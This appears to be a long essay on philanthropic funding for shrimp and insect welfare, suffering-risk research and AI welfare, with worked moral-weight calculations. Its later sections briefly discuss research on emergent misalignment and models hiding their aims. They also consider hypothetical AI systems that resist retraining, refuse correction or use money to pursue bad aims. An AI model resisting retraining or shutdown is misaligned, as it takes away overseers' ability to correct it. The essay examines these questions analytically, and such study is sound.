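| Species | Median | Low estimate (5th percentile) | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Shrimps | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 | 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 | 0.196 |
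| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 | 0.073 |

A human counts as 1. An animal can score above 1 because some species may experience more in a second than humans do.

To fund a shrimp project, an animal team doesn't have to compare shrimps with people. It only has to know whether the project meets its own bar. Suppose the team's last dollar gives 100 chickens a less painful death, and a dollar for the shrimp project does the same for 1,400 shrimps. The chicken figure is invented, while the shrimp figure is one charity's estimate of how many it helps per dollar each year. If each death improves by the same share of the animal's welfare range, for the same length of time, the relative score is

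(1,400 × probability of sentience × welfare range if sentient) / (100 × 0.332).

Multiplying a 31% chance of sentience by a welfare range of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.031, the published median. At that weight, the score is 43.4 / 33.2, or 1.3, so the team should fund the project, though other weights give very different answers.

| Assumption about shrimps | Weight | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly not sentient | 0 | 0 |
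| 1% chance of sentience, range 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 20% chance of sentience, range 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 31% chance of sentience, range 0.1 | 0.031 | 1.3 |
| Mean estimate instead of median | 0.19 | 8 |
| High estimate | 1.149 | 48 |

The project breaks even at a weight of about 0.024, so it would narrowly fail if shrimps had the same median as crabs. The mean comes from Laura Duffy's technical report, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, which gives shrimps a mean of 0.19 and a median of 0.029 in a version that also counts neurons. The mean is so much higher because a minority of the simulations give shrimps a very large weight. A funder that maximises expected value would normally use the mean, and so would rate the project as outstanding even though it is marginal by the median.

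The probability of sentience is a rough guess. The project had not studied shrimp sentience, so Duffy used the figures for crabs, which three researchers had estimated in 2019. Rethink Priorities thinks there is no good argument for a probability below 1% for the invertebrates it studied. But a funder could accept that and still reject the shrimp project, which scores only 0.04 if the probability of sentience is 1%.

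This uncertainty also differs from ordinary doubt about whether a project will work, because helping more shrimps does not spread the risk. If shrimps feel nothing, every dollar spent on them is wasted. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* for its Cross-Cause Fund therefore keeps the probability that an animal has moral status separate from its moral weight. A cautious donor may treat helping an animal that has a 50% chance of feeling pain differently from helping one that certainly feels pain, but half as intensely as a human. The expected value is the same, but only the first is a gamble.

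### Can anyone trust the weights?

Open Philanthropy helped pay for this research but did not adopt its results. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities* reproduces the text of two grants, totalling $315,500, partly meant to update the assumptions behind worldview diversification. In a 2023 forum comment, Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, wrote that it did not use Rethink Priorities' weights and that its own were lower. But lower weights for all animals would not in themselves count against shrimps, because if a funder halves the weights of both chickens and shrimps, for example, the relative score above stays the same.

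The more serious objection concerns the comparison between large and small animals. In the discussion below Oehlsen's comment, Carl Shulman argued that the project's choice of humans as the fixed unit had largely determined its conclusions in advance. Open Philanthropy had been reluctant to average across worldviews because of the same problem with units.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that a shrimp's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, and a 1% chance that it is a millionth, which is roughly the ratio of their neurons. If a human counts as 1, the expected value of a shrimp is

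0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.099.

If a shrimp counts as 1, the expected value of a human is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,010,

which makes a shrimp worth about 0.0001 of a human. The beliefs are the same in both cases, but the shrimp's weight falls by a factor of about 1,000. A chicken has about one neuron for every 390 in a human, so the same switch cuts its weight by only a little more than half. The shrimp project would end up far below the animal team's bar.

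Rethink Priorities replied that more neurons could also mean less intense pain, because a smarter animal may need less pain to avoid danger. On other theories, the number of neurons makes no difference. Rethink Priorities wanted a method that would not let an improbable theory determine the result just because it predicts the largest gap between species. It thought the gap between elephants and fruit flies might be a few orders of magnitude, but perhaps not five or six.

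This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks small animals count for almost nothing. It is a weaker defense of the shrimp project, which could fail even if the medians are only ten times too high for shrimps relative to chickens.

Others criticise how the project built its estimates. *Reasons To Be Skeptical of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (Brobin, 2026) points out that many traits have never been studied in many of the species, and that the main model records a trait only as present or absent, so a shrimp and a bonobo, for example, would both count as "social". Bob Fischer, who led the project, agreed with all of Brobin's criticisms and called the models "toy models". But he noted that correcting the flaws would raise some estimates and lower others, and said people should have little confidence in the alternatives too.

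### What the farm animal budget paid for

Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme included invertebrates despite this doubt. *The Promise and Perils of Insect Farming* (Bollard, 2021) discussed insects in the programme's newsletter. In September 2022 the programme gave $300,000 to the Shrimp Welfare Project, a new charity working with shrimp farmers and buyers (Open Philanthropy, *Shrimp Welfare Project*). A further grant, awarded in November 2023, provided $2 million over two years (Good Ventures, *Shrimp Welfare Project*, 2023).

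Research also got money. Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities* (2022) lists $468,004 for work on welfare and sentience, especially in poorly understood species. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities* (2023) lists four grants totalling $3,253,550 for farm animal research, but does not give the share for invertebrates.

So when Good Ventures withdrew in June 2024, invertebrates had a budget, a specialist and growing grants. What they lacked was the donor's conviction.

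The Shrimp Welfare Project depended on Open Philanthropy for 80–90% of its funding. Open Philanthropy's grant was due to end in late 2025, and The Navigation Fund committed bridge funding for roughly one more year.

Rethink Priorities has since said that it expects to spend about $915,000 on invertebrate projects through the end of 2026, all of it from donations made for that purpose. It does not plan to spend unrestricted money on invertebrate-specific projects, partly because several of its main unrestricted donors have other preferences. Funding for invertebrate work can therefore be insecure even at an organisation known for it.

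### Did countable results bring in money?

The Shrimp Welfare Project's main programme gives shrimp producers electrical stunners, which are meant to make shrimps unconscious before slaughter. Without them, shrimps often suffocate or die in a slurry of ice and water. A stunner costs about $55,000, and each producer that receives one agrees to stun at least 120 million shrimps a year. That comes to about 2,200 shrimps per dollar in the first year.

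Donors could see quick progress. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* (2025) counted eight stunners in place and agreements for 17, which would cover about 3.3 billion shrimps a year. Aaron Boddy, the Shrimp Welfare Project's chief operations officer, reported in *Shrimp Welfare Project's 100B ambition* (2025) that by late 2025 the charity had 24 commitments, covering about 4.5 billion, and 11 supermarket chains had adopted shrimp welfare policies. He also wrote that the charity had no funding gap.

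It is harder to show that the results caused the donations. Open Philanthropy's second grant was much larger than its first, perhaps because early success impressed it, but funders often start with a small grant anyway. Good Ventures then left while the programme was still expanding. The Navigation Fund also rescued research on insects and wild animals, which had produced nothing comparable for the money, so stunners can't be the main reason for the rescue.

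The charity's income did not grow with the number of shrimps either. Animal Charity Evaluators reported revenue of $2.9 million in 2024, and its figures imply a projection of about the same for 2025. It thought the charity could use $3.6 million a year in 2026 and 2027. The charity could use another $5 million to $10 million for Boddy's larger ambitions, which include reaching 100 billion shrimps a year by 2030.

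Stunners probably helped the charity approach new donors. The grants it received already covered salaries and other overheads, so it could tell people that extra money would go towards more stunners. A public fundraiser in late 2025 aimed to raise $100,000, with another $50,000 in matching funds. That money would be useful, but it would be a small part of the charity's budget.

Other funders have become involved. EA Funds' *Animal Welfare Fund* lists establishing shrimp welfare as a field among its grantees' successes. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* reports a recommended grant of $148,000 to a partner organisation for corporate campaigns on shrimps. In 2025 a group of major donors convened by Farmed Animal Funders joined other funders in giving over $1.5 million to nine organisations working on aquatic animals, which include fish as well as shrimps.

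The headline numbers also include shrimps that producers have only promised to stun. According to *Two years of Shrimp Welfare Project*, the charity's first model made no allowance for broken promises. Animal Charity Evaluators saw a small risk that stunning could increase suffering, most likely if workers used the equipment badly. When asked how confident the charity was that its stunners worked, Boddy declined to give a figure because performance varied so much between farms. He wrote that improving the evidence might be the charity's biggest focus in 2026, even if this slowed expansion.

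Estimates of the suffering prevented are even less reliable. The charity also runs a programme in India that removes sludge from shrimp ponds. In its review, Animal Charity Evaluators estimates that the programme averts 729 "suffering-adjusted days" per dollar, each roughly equal to a day of intense pain for one animal. *Shrimp Welfare Project's 100B ambition* gives the same evaluator's figure as 299.

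### Why shrimps did better than insects

*Support Critical Research on Insect Welfare* says that people farm over a trillion insects a year and regularly microwave, bake or boil them alive. Using Rethink Priorities' median weight for black soldier flies, a trillion insects count the same as 13 billion humans. By the same method, 440 billion shrimps count the same as almost 14 billion humans. These totals don't account for how long the animals live or how badly farms treat them, but they suggest that neither insect nor shrimp welfare is clearly the larger problem.

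The insect figure may be too high, because farms kill many of these flies as larvae. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on* quotes Duffy as saying that Fischer had adult insects in mind as the limit of the method, and that he included silkworms, which are juveniles, to see what the model implied rather than because he thought it applied to them.

Work on insects has attracted much less money than work on shrimps. The Arthropoda Foundation, which funds research on insect welfare, spent about $175,000 in 2025, including about $160,000 on seven studies. It wanted to spend at least $205,000 in 2026. Fischer, Waldhorn and abrahamrowe (2024) said in *Help Fund Insect Welfare Science* that they founded it because ordinary science funders would not pay for such work and effective altruists concentrated on advocacy.

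The foundation has said that a staff member could help develop new projects, but it has been operating at capacity without one. It faces the specialist problem from the earlier break-even example, since a $300,000 salary would exceed its entire budget.

Shrimps and insects belonged to the same farm animal budget at Open Philanthropy, and The Navigation Fund rescued work on both, so the budget can't explain why shrimps later did better. A plausible explanation is that shrimp advocates had equipment ready to install. Insect researchers had found a laboratory willing to develop electrical stunning for fly larvae, but they could not yet offer farms a tested method.

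Shrimps had other advantages, though. British law has recognised them as sentient since 2022, and a few large supermarkets can influence many of their suppliers. Donors may also find shrimps easier to care about. Wild Animal Initiative nearly reached its 2026 budget target without being able to count any animals it had helped, so charities don't always need a measurable intervention to raise money. Most likely, the shared budget kept both kinds of work going, while the stunners gave shrimp advocates a better chance of finding new donors.

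Wild invertebrates have neither advantage. Fishing kills an estimated 25 trillion wild shrimps a year, more than 50 times the number killed on farms. The Shrimp Welfare Project has supported a prototype machine for stunning scampi on fishing boats, but it sets aside only about 10% of its budget for exploratory projects of all kinds.

The multiplication becomes hard to control when it includes even smaller animals. A commenter on *Shrimp Welfare Project's 100B ambition* calculated that stunning could affect soil animals more than it helps shrimp. On the commenter's assumptions, this would happen if slightly higher shrimp prices led people to replace just 0.0374% of the affected shrimp with farmed fish. The commenter could not tell whether the effect on soil animals would be good or bad. Boddy agreed that research on them would be valuable, but doubted that it could absorb millions of dollars.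 A funder that counts every animal its grants might affect may end up unable to say whether any of them do good, so it is defensible to count only animals with some evidence of sentience.

### What changes when the beneficiaries may not be sentient

Better results persuade only donors who already think a cause's beneficiaries might matter enough. In the worked example, a cheaper stunner that doubled the number of shrimps helped per dollar would raise the score from 1.3 to 2.6 for a donor who accepts the median weight. For a donor who gives shrimps a 1% chance of sentience, the score would rise from 0.04 to 0.08, and the donor would still be right to refuse. Advocates therefore need to know whether a donor doubts that the project works or that its beneficiaries matter. Research on sentience could change the second donor's mind, although Open Philanthropy's experience shows that a funder can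 pay for such research without accepting its conclusions.

AI welfare faces the same doubt about its beneficiaries, who are also much harder to count. People who disagree about whether shrimp feel pain can still agree that a farm holds a million of them. In the discussion below Oehlsen's comment, Shulman imagined a single networked AI mind controlling billions of robot bodies. He warned against assigning it only a millionth or a billionth of the welfare of the same robots running separately. The number of beneficiaries, the firmest figure in the shrimp calculation, would then be as uncertain as the rest.

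Shrimp advocates also know which farms to approach and can offer them a stunner. AI developers are just as easy to find, but nobody has anything equivalent to offer them, because it is unclear what would make an AI system's life better.

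## What happened to the funding of research on suffering risks?

Research on suffering risks has very little to count compared with a shrimp charity, because most of the beings it hopes to protect do not exist yet and success means that a catastrophe does not happen. The field is also tiny. Its main organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, planned to spend $1.83 million in 2021. Unlike the animal causes, though, the field has had a wealthy donor that set out to fund it.

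### A long-term cause that is not mainly about survival

S-risk researchers look as far ahead as long-termist funders do, but they worry more about how bad the future could be than about whether there is one. Most of the suffering they fear would probably be experienced by artificial minds, so their concern for non-humans resembles that of animal funders. But animal funders mostly want results within years, and nobody can show that research on AI bargaining has helped any animals.

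The Center grew out of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that had earlier run projects on global health, farm animals and wild animals, and its grants partly reflect that history. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, the Center's grantmaking fund gave Animal Ethics $47,409 in 2020 for work on wild animal suffering. Although the fund itself serves an orphan cause, its managers treated wild animal suffering, another orphan cause, as a borderline case. They hoped the work would change people's moral outlook for the long term, but they worried that animal activists might do accidental harm, for example by calling for the destruction of rainforests, and wanted to check whether such work was robustly valuable before giving more.

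### How narrow is the target?

In a 2018 post, Open Philanthropy described a long-termist view that treats creating happy people as a real good, so survival matters because of everyone who could live afterwards. Donors who reject that premise but still care about the far future might put all their effort into averting a future full of suffering, or into improving humanity's course in some other way. In one bracketed sentence, Open Philanthropy called this a "narrower target" than preventing extinction. It thought this would take even more willingness to give on the basis of speculation, but did not estimate how much narrower the target was.

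The size of the prize matters too. Suppose that if civilisation survives, there is a 90% chance of a good future worth 100 and a 10% chance of a terrible one worth −100. The average future is then worth

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80.

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that, or 0.8. Moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the good one is worth 1% of the 200-point difference between them, or 2. On these invented numbers, an s-risk project does more good per dollar than an extinction project if a dollar spent on it shifts the probability more than 40% as much as a dollar spent on preventing extinction.

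If a donor values the terrible future at −1,000, the average is −10, so survival on its own would be slightly bad. Moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the good one would be worth 11. The 2018 remark could therefore be true without settling the question, because it compares only how much money can change the odds, not what each change is worth.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk think s-risks could come from malice, accident or conflict. They concentrate on conflict between powerful AI systems, which might threaten to cause suffering to win concessions. In a discussion of the plans for 2020, one of them explained that it was hard to picture future technology in enough detail to plan around specific scenarios, so they preferred measures that should help in many scenarios, such as research on peaceful bargaining. An example is the "safe Pareto improvement",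 a change to how AI systems bargain that leaves no party worse off than it would otherwise have been. The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that staff had started drafting policies that would encourage AI companies to adopt such methods.

Some of the Center's work has been useful to people with no special interest in s-risks. The Center contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious more generally. It also led work on inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks a model for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. Anthropic found the technique effective in its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the Center to join OpenAI, thought that s-risks and cooperation between AI systems were a high priority under almost any ethical view.

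If that is right, an ordinary AI safety budget could pay for much of the work. But the Center accepts that many intuitive measures could make s-risks worse, and that efforts to promote its bargaining methods might undermine those methods. It is still studying when its proposals would be safe to carry out. These concerns give the 2018 remark some support. They seem a fair reason to keep the budget small, but a weak one for having no budget, especially since Open Philanthropy had merged its long-term worldviews under a single measure that gave suffering no separate weight.

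### Money from budgets with other aims

Open Philanthropy did recommend $1 million over two years for the Effective Altruism Foundation's research and running costs. Good Ventures lists the July 2019 grant under Effective Altruism, the heading for work on the movement itself. Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering but felt "ambivalent" about the foundation's record, because such speculative work could be counterproductive unless communicated carefully. It may have been thinking of results like the −10 above, which could lead someone to welcome extinction.

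As with wild animals, the money came from a neighbouring budget. This time the funder also wanted to influence how the grantee presented its cause. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the foundation and similar grantees to emphasise goals that different value systems share.

Nick Beckstead, one of the two people who investigated the grant, also worked with the foundation on two sets of writing guidelines. One encouraged long-termist authors to discuss s-risks and other ways the future could go wrong. The other asked authors worried about suffering to present pessimistic views with more nuance and include some of the best arguments against them. This resembles the deals between worldviews that Open Philanthropy had imagined in 2018, except that the two sides exchanged attention to each other's views as well as money.

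One reader thought the deal was lopsided because long-termists gave up little by mentioning astronomical suffering, which almost everyone already agrees would be terrible, while the other side had to weaken its own case. The foundation replied that the two sets of guidelines asked for similar things, that most people it consulted approved, and that balanced arguments would persuade more readers. The terms do look uneven, which is unsurprising when one side has most of the money. The Center still kept to them, and after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022.

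In 2023, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, another funder of long-term causes, answered a question about whether groups such as the Center could compete with the fund's usual applicants. The manager could imagine it, especially if the fund's bar fell to where the manager thought it should be, but said it would depend on each project's details and the people running it. The manager was speaking only personally, had made no calculation, was not entirely sure what most of these groups did from day to day, and had a small conflict of interest with one of them.

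The manager also saw a case for supporting junior researchers in the field, because a reasonable number go on to do important work in other long-term areas. Both funders therefore valued the field partly for how it could help their other goals. In this case, such partial counting gave them a reason to fund it.

### A donor of its own

The field's own donor started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Fundraiser 2020* (2020) described it as a new foundation committed to using all its money, about $45 million, to reduce suffering risks.

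Much of that money came from cryptocurrency. Ruairi Donnelly, an early employee of the trading firm Alameda, became chief of staff at FTX when the exchange launched. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, he asked to take $562,000 of his salary in FTX's own tokens at five cents each, and FTX sent about 11.2 million of them to the charity, which he had co-founded. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* puts the proceeds at $150 million, or more than $13 a token.

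The donor's fortune was large, but its value changed sharply. Successive versions of an EA Forum entry put it at about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in May 2021, $550 million that September (mostly in hard-to-sell assets) and $200 million in July 2022.

Its largest known commitments from that period went to newer institutions. The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry lists $15 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies the foundations of cooperative AI. Both work on a subject close to the Center's interest in AI conflict, but one that also appeals to people who have never heard of s-risks.

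The Center received much less. At its 2021 budget, $45 million would have funded it for more than 24 years. The donor promised roughly its fair share of the Center's costs, and with that promise the Center extended its reserves from 6.5 months of spending to 7.3. The Center still had to ask the public for $550,000, and the 28 gifts on its fundraising page ranged from $10 to $28,000.

Paying only a share is a sensible way to avoid the giver's dilemma that GiveWell faced, because it leaves other donors a reason to contribute. It works less well when few other donors want to contribute.

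### The 2023 shortfall and the recovery

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $30 million of the charity's money was stuck on the exchange. The Center on Long-Term Risk soon ran short as well. It cut its original 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts, so that its money would last six months. Its *Transparency* page attributes the smaller budget to a funding shortfall. The Center blamed the shortfall only on "recent events", so a connection with FTX is likely but unconfirmed.

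The Center wanted at least another $750,000, enough to extend its reserves to nine months and give it time to seek a grant from a large institution. Its main target was $2.17 million, which would have let it reverse some of the cuts. Even with a donor devoted to s-risks, it had to apply to funders whose budgets it fitted poorly.

By December 2025 the Center was planning to grow again, and sought $400,000 to hire up to four researchers and a community coordinator while keeping its target of 12 months' reserves. Its executive director had stepped down in January 2025, and one of the two people who took over had left in August. Staff departures had already forced it to scale back its efforts to bring new people into the field.

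The Center on Long-Term Risk's grantmaking fund shrank more noticeably. The Center lists a single grant of $251,060 in 2021, for research on AI bargaining at the University of Michigan, and ten smaller grants in 2024. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, the fund made only three grants, the largest of which was $5,000.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, a smaller research group, has had less funding to lose. In an early appeal for donations, it said its budget was very limited and that it had only recently started paying researchers.

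### Is the field short of ideas or money?

A member of the Center's staff who worked on its grantmaking fund thought that ideas were scarcer than money. In a forum comment, the staff member offered to help arrange grants of tens of millions of dollars for individual projects. The writer considered FTX's philanthropic arm a likely source of money, so the comment must date from before the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

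The staff member estimated that donors had set aside assets in the low hundreds of millions of dollars specifically for s-risks. Polaris Ventures had about $200 million in July 2022, so most of this money may have belonged to one donor. Long-termist causes in general had roughly a hundred times as much, but they had far more people to spend it, so the difference per person was probably no more than about tenfold.

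The staff member would much rather have had more good projects than more money. A lack of ideas held back small grants, while large grants needed both ideas and money. But the staff member called these quick guesses that might change substantially after 15 minutes' thought, and added that the funders would probably spend more right away if they had significantly more money. The estimate is also at least four years old, and the donor's wealth and aims have since changed, so it can't be used to describe the field today.

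There is other evidence that good projects were hard to find. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation's fund made six grants totaling $221,306 but could not place another $600,000, partly because it had failed to hire a grants analyst. In 2025 the Center's summer research fellowship received a record number of applications, but the Center accepted only four people so that it could keep standards high and mentor each of them well.

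In both cases the field seems to have lacked experienced people more than ideas. An analyst might have found projects for the $600,000, and more mentors could have trained more of the applicants. A larger budget could pay for such people, but developing their experience would still take time. The break-even calculation for a specialist applies only if a funder can hire one, which the foundation couldn't do in 2019 even though it had the money.

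The claim that ideas are scarce also applies better to new projects than to existing organisations. The Center, for example, already had plans for the money when it cut its 2023 budget. The smaller number of grants since 2025 doesn't show that there were no good applications either, because the fund may have had less money to give or less staff time to assess them.

### What a dedicated donor can and cannot do

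Macroscopic's money probably helped the field survive as a separate subject. Without it, researchers would have depended more on funders that valued their work mainly for contributing to AI safety or the wider movement. The research continued after the FTX collapse and the Center's changes of leadership.

But the field has remained small. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry puts the donor's 2025 grants at around $30 million, so the Center's entire appeal for 2026, $400,000, came to little more than 1% of that. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes a team of 14 that puts up to $100 million a year into grants and investments. Macroscopic could presumably have covered the appeal easily. It may want other donors to share the cost, or it may think its other options do more good.

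Its stated aims have also broadened. They now include reducing existential risks from conflict, preventing the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improving AI welfare, which it supports partly through a group of funders called the Digital Sentience Consortium. It also funds work on animals. S-risk researchers have long studied conflict and malevolence, so some of the change may be the original purpose restated in terms that more people accept. But a donor that starts with one cause can later add others, and work on the original cause then has to compete with them for money.

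The Center has other supporters. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* records a $200,000 grant in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with money from Jaan Tallinn. The Cooperative AI Foundation has also paid for some of the Center's research, but Macroscopic's predecessor committed $15 million to that foundation. The Center's income is therefore less diverse than its list of donors suggests. Macroscopic's wealth may also be concentrated, since it invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds and may still hold the shares.

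The field's funders and researchers also overlap. In 2022 Donnelly chaired the Center's board, and the Center's staff had already begun advising the foundation Donnelly co-founded. Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering sat on the same board and helped manage the Center's grantmaking fund. That fund does not give money to the Center itself because of the conflict of interest.

Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small. It means that the people judging proposals understand them, but also that few outsiders check whether the research is any good. The Center asks external researchers for feedback, but a series of posts it published in 2022 on preventing AI conflict attracted little engagement. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was glad that somebody was doing the Center's work and saw occasional progress, but thought it put effort into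 obvious dead ends. A donor that already shares the Center's priorities can keep funding it without settling whether Soares was right, while an outside funder with its own specialist would have more reason to find out.

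## Which budget does AI welfare belong to, and who pays for it now?

Macroscopic Ventures also helps fund AI welfare, a field about as small as research on s-risks. In *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, Birnbaum (2026) roughly estimated that fewer than 50 people work on digital minds full time, with funding in the low millions of dollars, while AI safety has a few thousand full-time researchers and a few hundred million dollars. The gap may exist because AI welfare work fits no single budget, or because there is still little of it to fund.

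### What each worldview might see in the work

People in AI welfare do roughly four kinds of work. Some try to find out which processes in a brain or computer produce conscious experience. Some test AI models for signs of preferences or feelings. Lawyers and policy researchers consider what standing such systems should have. Others train newcomers to the field.

The table shows how staff working under each of Coefficient Giving's four worldviews might judge this work. Coefficient Giving has published no such assessment, so the entries are inferences from its descriptions of the worldviews.

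| Worldview | Possible benefit | Evidence staff would want | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Health and Wellbeing | Fewer people misled or distressed by AI that seems conscious | Measured gains in people's health or income | Less money for the world's poorest people |
| Global Catastrophic Risk | Better ways to tell what AI systems want | A plausible route from the project to lower risk | Sympathy for AI gets in the way of safety measures |
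| Scientific and Technological Progress | Better theories of consciousness and tests for it | Results that other scientists can build on | Early restrictions on useful research |
| Animal-Inclusive | Less suffering among AI systems, if staff count them | Signs of sentience, and some idea of how many beings benefit | Less money for animals |

Consciousness research fits the science worldview best, since a good theory would help other scientists for decades. A health team might value it if it helped doctors understand patients who cannot communicate, but would probably have to wait a long time. An animal team also has reason to be interested, because the same theories bear on whether shrimps and insects feel anything. But the philosopher Ned Block, whose paper is included in The Digital Minds Newsletter's review of 2025, thinks views on which AI systems can be conscious are opposed to views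 on which simple animals can be. An animal funder could therefore pay for research that strengthens the case for consciousness in insects and weakens it for AI, or the reverse.

A catastrophic-risk team has less reason to pay for this research. Birnbaum notes that the basic questions may be too hard to settle before they matter, and that future AI systems may answer them more easily. But people would still have to decide whether to trust those answers, and they may need to have done much of the research themselves to do that.

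Welfare tests have more to offer a catastrophic-risk team. MATS's *Dillon Plunkett*, a page for applicants to a mentoring programme, lists projects suggested by the chief scientist of Eleos, a small nonprofit that studies AI welfare. One is to find out when the preferences that models report differ from those their choices reveal. Another is to check whether models describe themselves differently after long reasoning, or as their persona drifts during a long conversation. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is hiding its aims also needs to know when its account of itself is reliable, so these tests could be useful even if models feel nothing.

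An animal welfare team would ask how many beings a test helps and by how much, but nobody can say yet. One of the field's open questions, according to Longview Philanthropy, is whether an AI system's identity lies in the character it plays, the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the hardware or something else. The answer could change the number of beneficiaries from one to millions.

Legal work is harder to assign to a budget. According to MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*, Eleos would like to run a workshop where legal experts discuss AI personhood and recent state-level bills. Longview warns that false beliefs about the moral status of AI systems that merely seem conscious could cause people economic and psychological harm, so a health team might see some value in rules for such systems. But when Coefficient Giving's health side invited AI-related proposals in June 2026, Mousa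 (2026), in *Coefficient Giving RFP*, asked for work that measurably improves health and economic outcomes for individuals, which would be hard to promise for a legal workshop. An animal team might hope that legal standing for one kind of non-human would set a precedent for others.

Birnbaum thinks field-building mostly has the same strengths and weaknesses as the work it supports. *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship* offered 15 people a free week of training in Cambridge in August 2026. Suppose five of them go into AI safety, five into neuroscience and five into testing models for signs of suffering. A team that counts only people who go on to work on its own problem would credit the programme with five of the 15.

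### Can people protect AI systems and still control them?

Developers keep AI systems under control by monitoring them, testing them in staged situations, retraining them and shutting them down. If a system has interests, some of these practices may wrong it. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred describe a dilemma for anyone who would create an artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as people in all areas. The creator could leave the AI unaligned, meaning without goals that suit its makers, and risk catastrophe, or align it and, they argue, commit a serious moral wrong.

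How much protecting AI systems conflicts with controlling them depends on the kind of protection. Anthropic has introduced a button that lets a Claude model leave a distressing conversation. The company gives up little control by doing this, since its staff can still retrain or switch off the model. Letting AI systems hold money would be a bigger step, because a system with bad aims could use the money to pursue them. One group of researchers has advertised a project on economic rights for AI systems, called "Should We Give AIs a Wallet?" A right to refuse retraining would take away one of the main tools of control.

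Other measures might serve both goals. Eleos lists frameworks for cooperation between humans and AI among its research priorities. A system that expects people to treat it fairly may have less reason to resist them, although nobody has shown that this holds for very capable systems. Birnbaum also points out that AI safety and AI welfare depend on each other. A catastrophe would rule out any good future for digital minds, and much of the enormous value that people attribute to preventing catastrophe rests on the assumption that future digital minds will have lives that matter.

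Longview, which funds both fields, worries that people in public debate might deny future evidence about models' internal states, or feel so much sympathy for models that they block steps to reduce risk.

A funder could handle this with the relative scores from earlier. Suppose an animal team that counts AI systems gives a legal project 1.3, and the catastrophic-risk team gives it −0.5 because it would make dangerous systems harder to shut down. The total is 0.8, so the funder should decline. If the project is redesigned to let developers shut systems down in an emergency, the scores might become 1.2 and −0.1. The total would then be 1.1, and the project would be worth funding. These figures are invented, but they show why catastrophic-risk staff should have a say in some projects they would never fund.

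### One published boundary

In its call for proposals on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving excluded any work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". It invited legal research, on liability and antitrust for example, so someone with a proposal about the legal standing of AI systems could have applied, but only by arguing that the work would make a catastrophe less likely. Any benefit to the AI systems themselves would probably not have counted in the proposal's favour.

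Nothing suggests that the funder had AI welfare in mind when it wrote this rule. The rule also excludes most research on copyright and everyday privacy, and proposals would be hard to compare if the programme accepted everything to do with AI. For this programme, the funder preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and thought other funders should ideally support anything smaller. Impala's *Eleos AI Research Inc* puts that group's entire 2024 operating budget at around $300,000, so many projects in the field would have been too small even if the programme had accepted the subject.

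Coefficient Giving has another fund for catastrophic risks that its AI and biosecurity funds do not cover. But its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines these as risks of severe harm to humans. Read literally, that excludes a future in which billions of AI systems suffer, unless people suffer too. The worldview behind the fund also covers lasting limits on humanity's potential, so an applicant could argue that a civilisation which depends on suffering machines has fallen far short of that potential, though the staff would have to accept an unusual interpretation of catastrophic risk.

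Funding for AI risk has gone to AI welfare research before. Some years ago Open Philanthropy gave $237,931 to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and $210,552 to the Université de Montréal for research on AI consciousness and moral patienthood. Longterm Wiki's *Mila* and *Université de Montréal* reproduce the funder's descriptions, which place both grants under potential risks from advanced AI, so the money came from a neighbouring budget, as it did for wild animals.

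### Who pays for the work now

In 2025 Longview, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures formed the Digital Sentience Consortium and invited applications for research fellowships, career changes and applied projects. The Digital Minds Newsletter describes this as the first large-scale funding call for the field. Longview ran a similar call in 2026, with typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million. Fellows could receive $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years, often through a university. Longview was less interested in purely theoretical philosophy of mind, so even a specialist funder gives part of the field lower priority.

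Outsiders can't easily work out how much Longview Philanthropy has spent on digital minds. It directed over $50 million in 2025, but that total includes money for work on AI safety and nuclear weapons. Its Digital Sentience Fund is open to donors who give more than $100,000, and only they receive its reports. Longview says privacy lets it support more ambitious or confidential projects. That is reasonable, but it also prevents other donors from seeing what still needs money.

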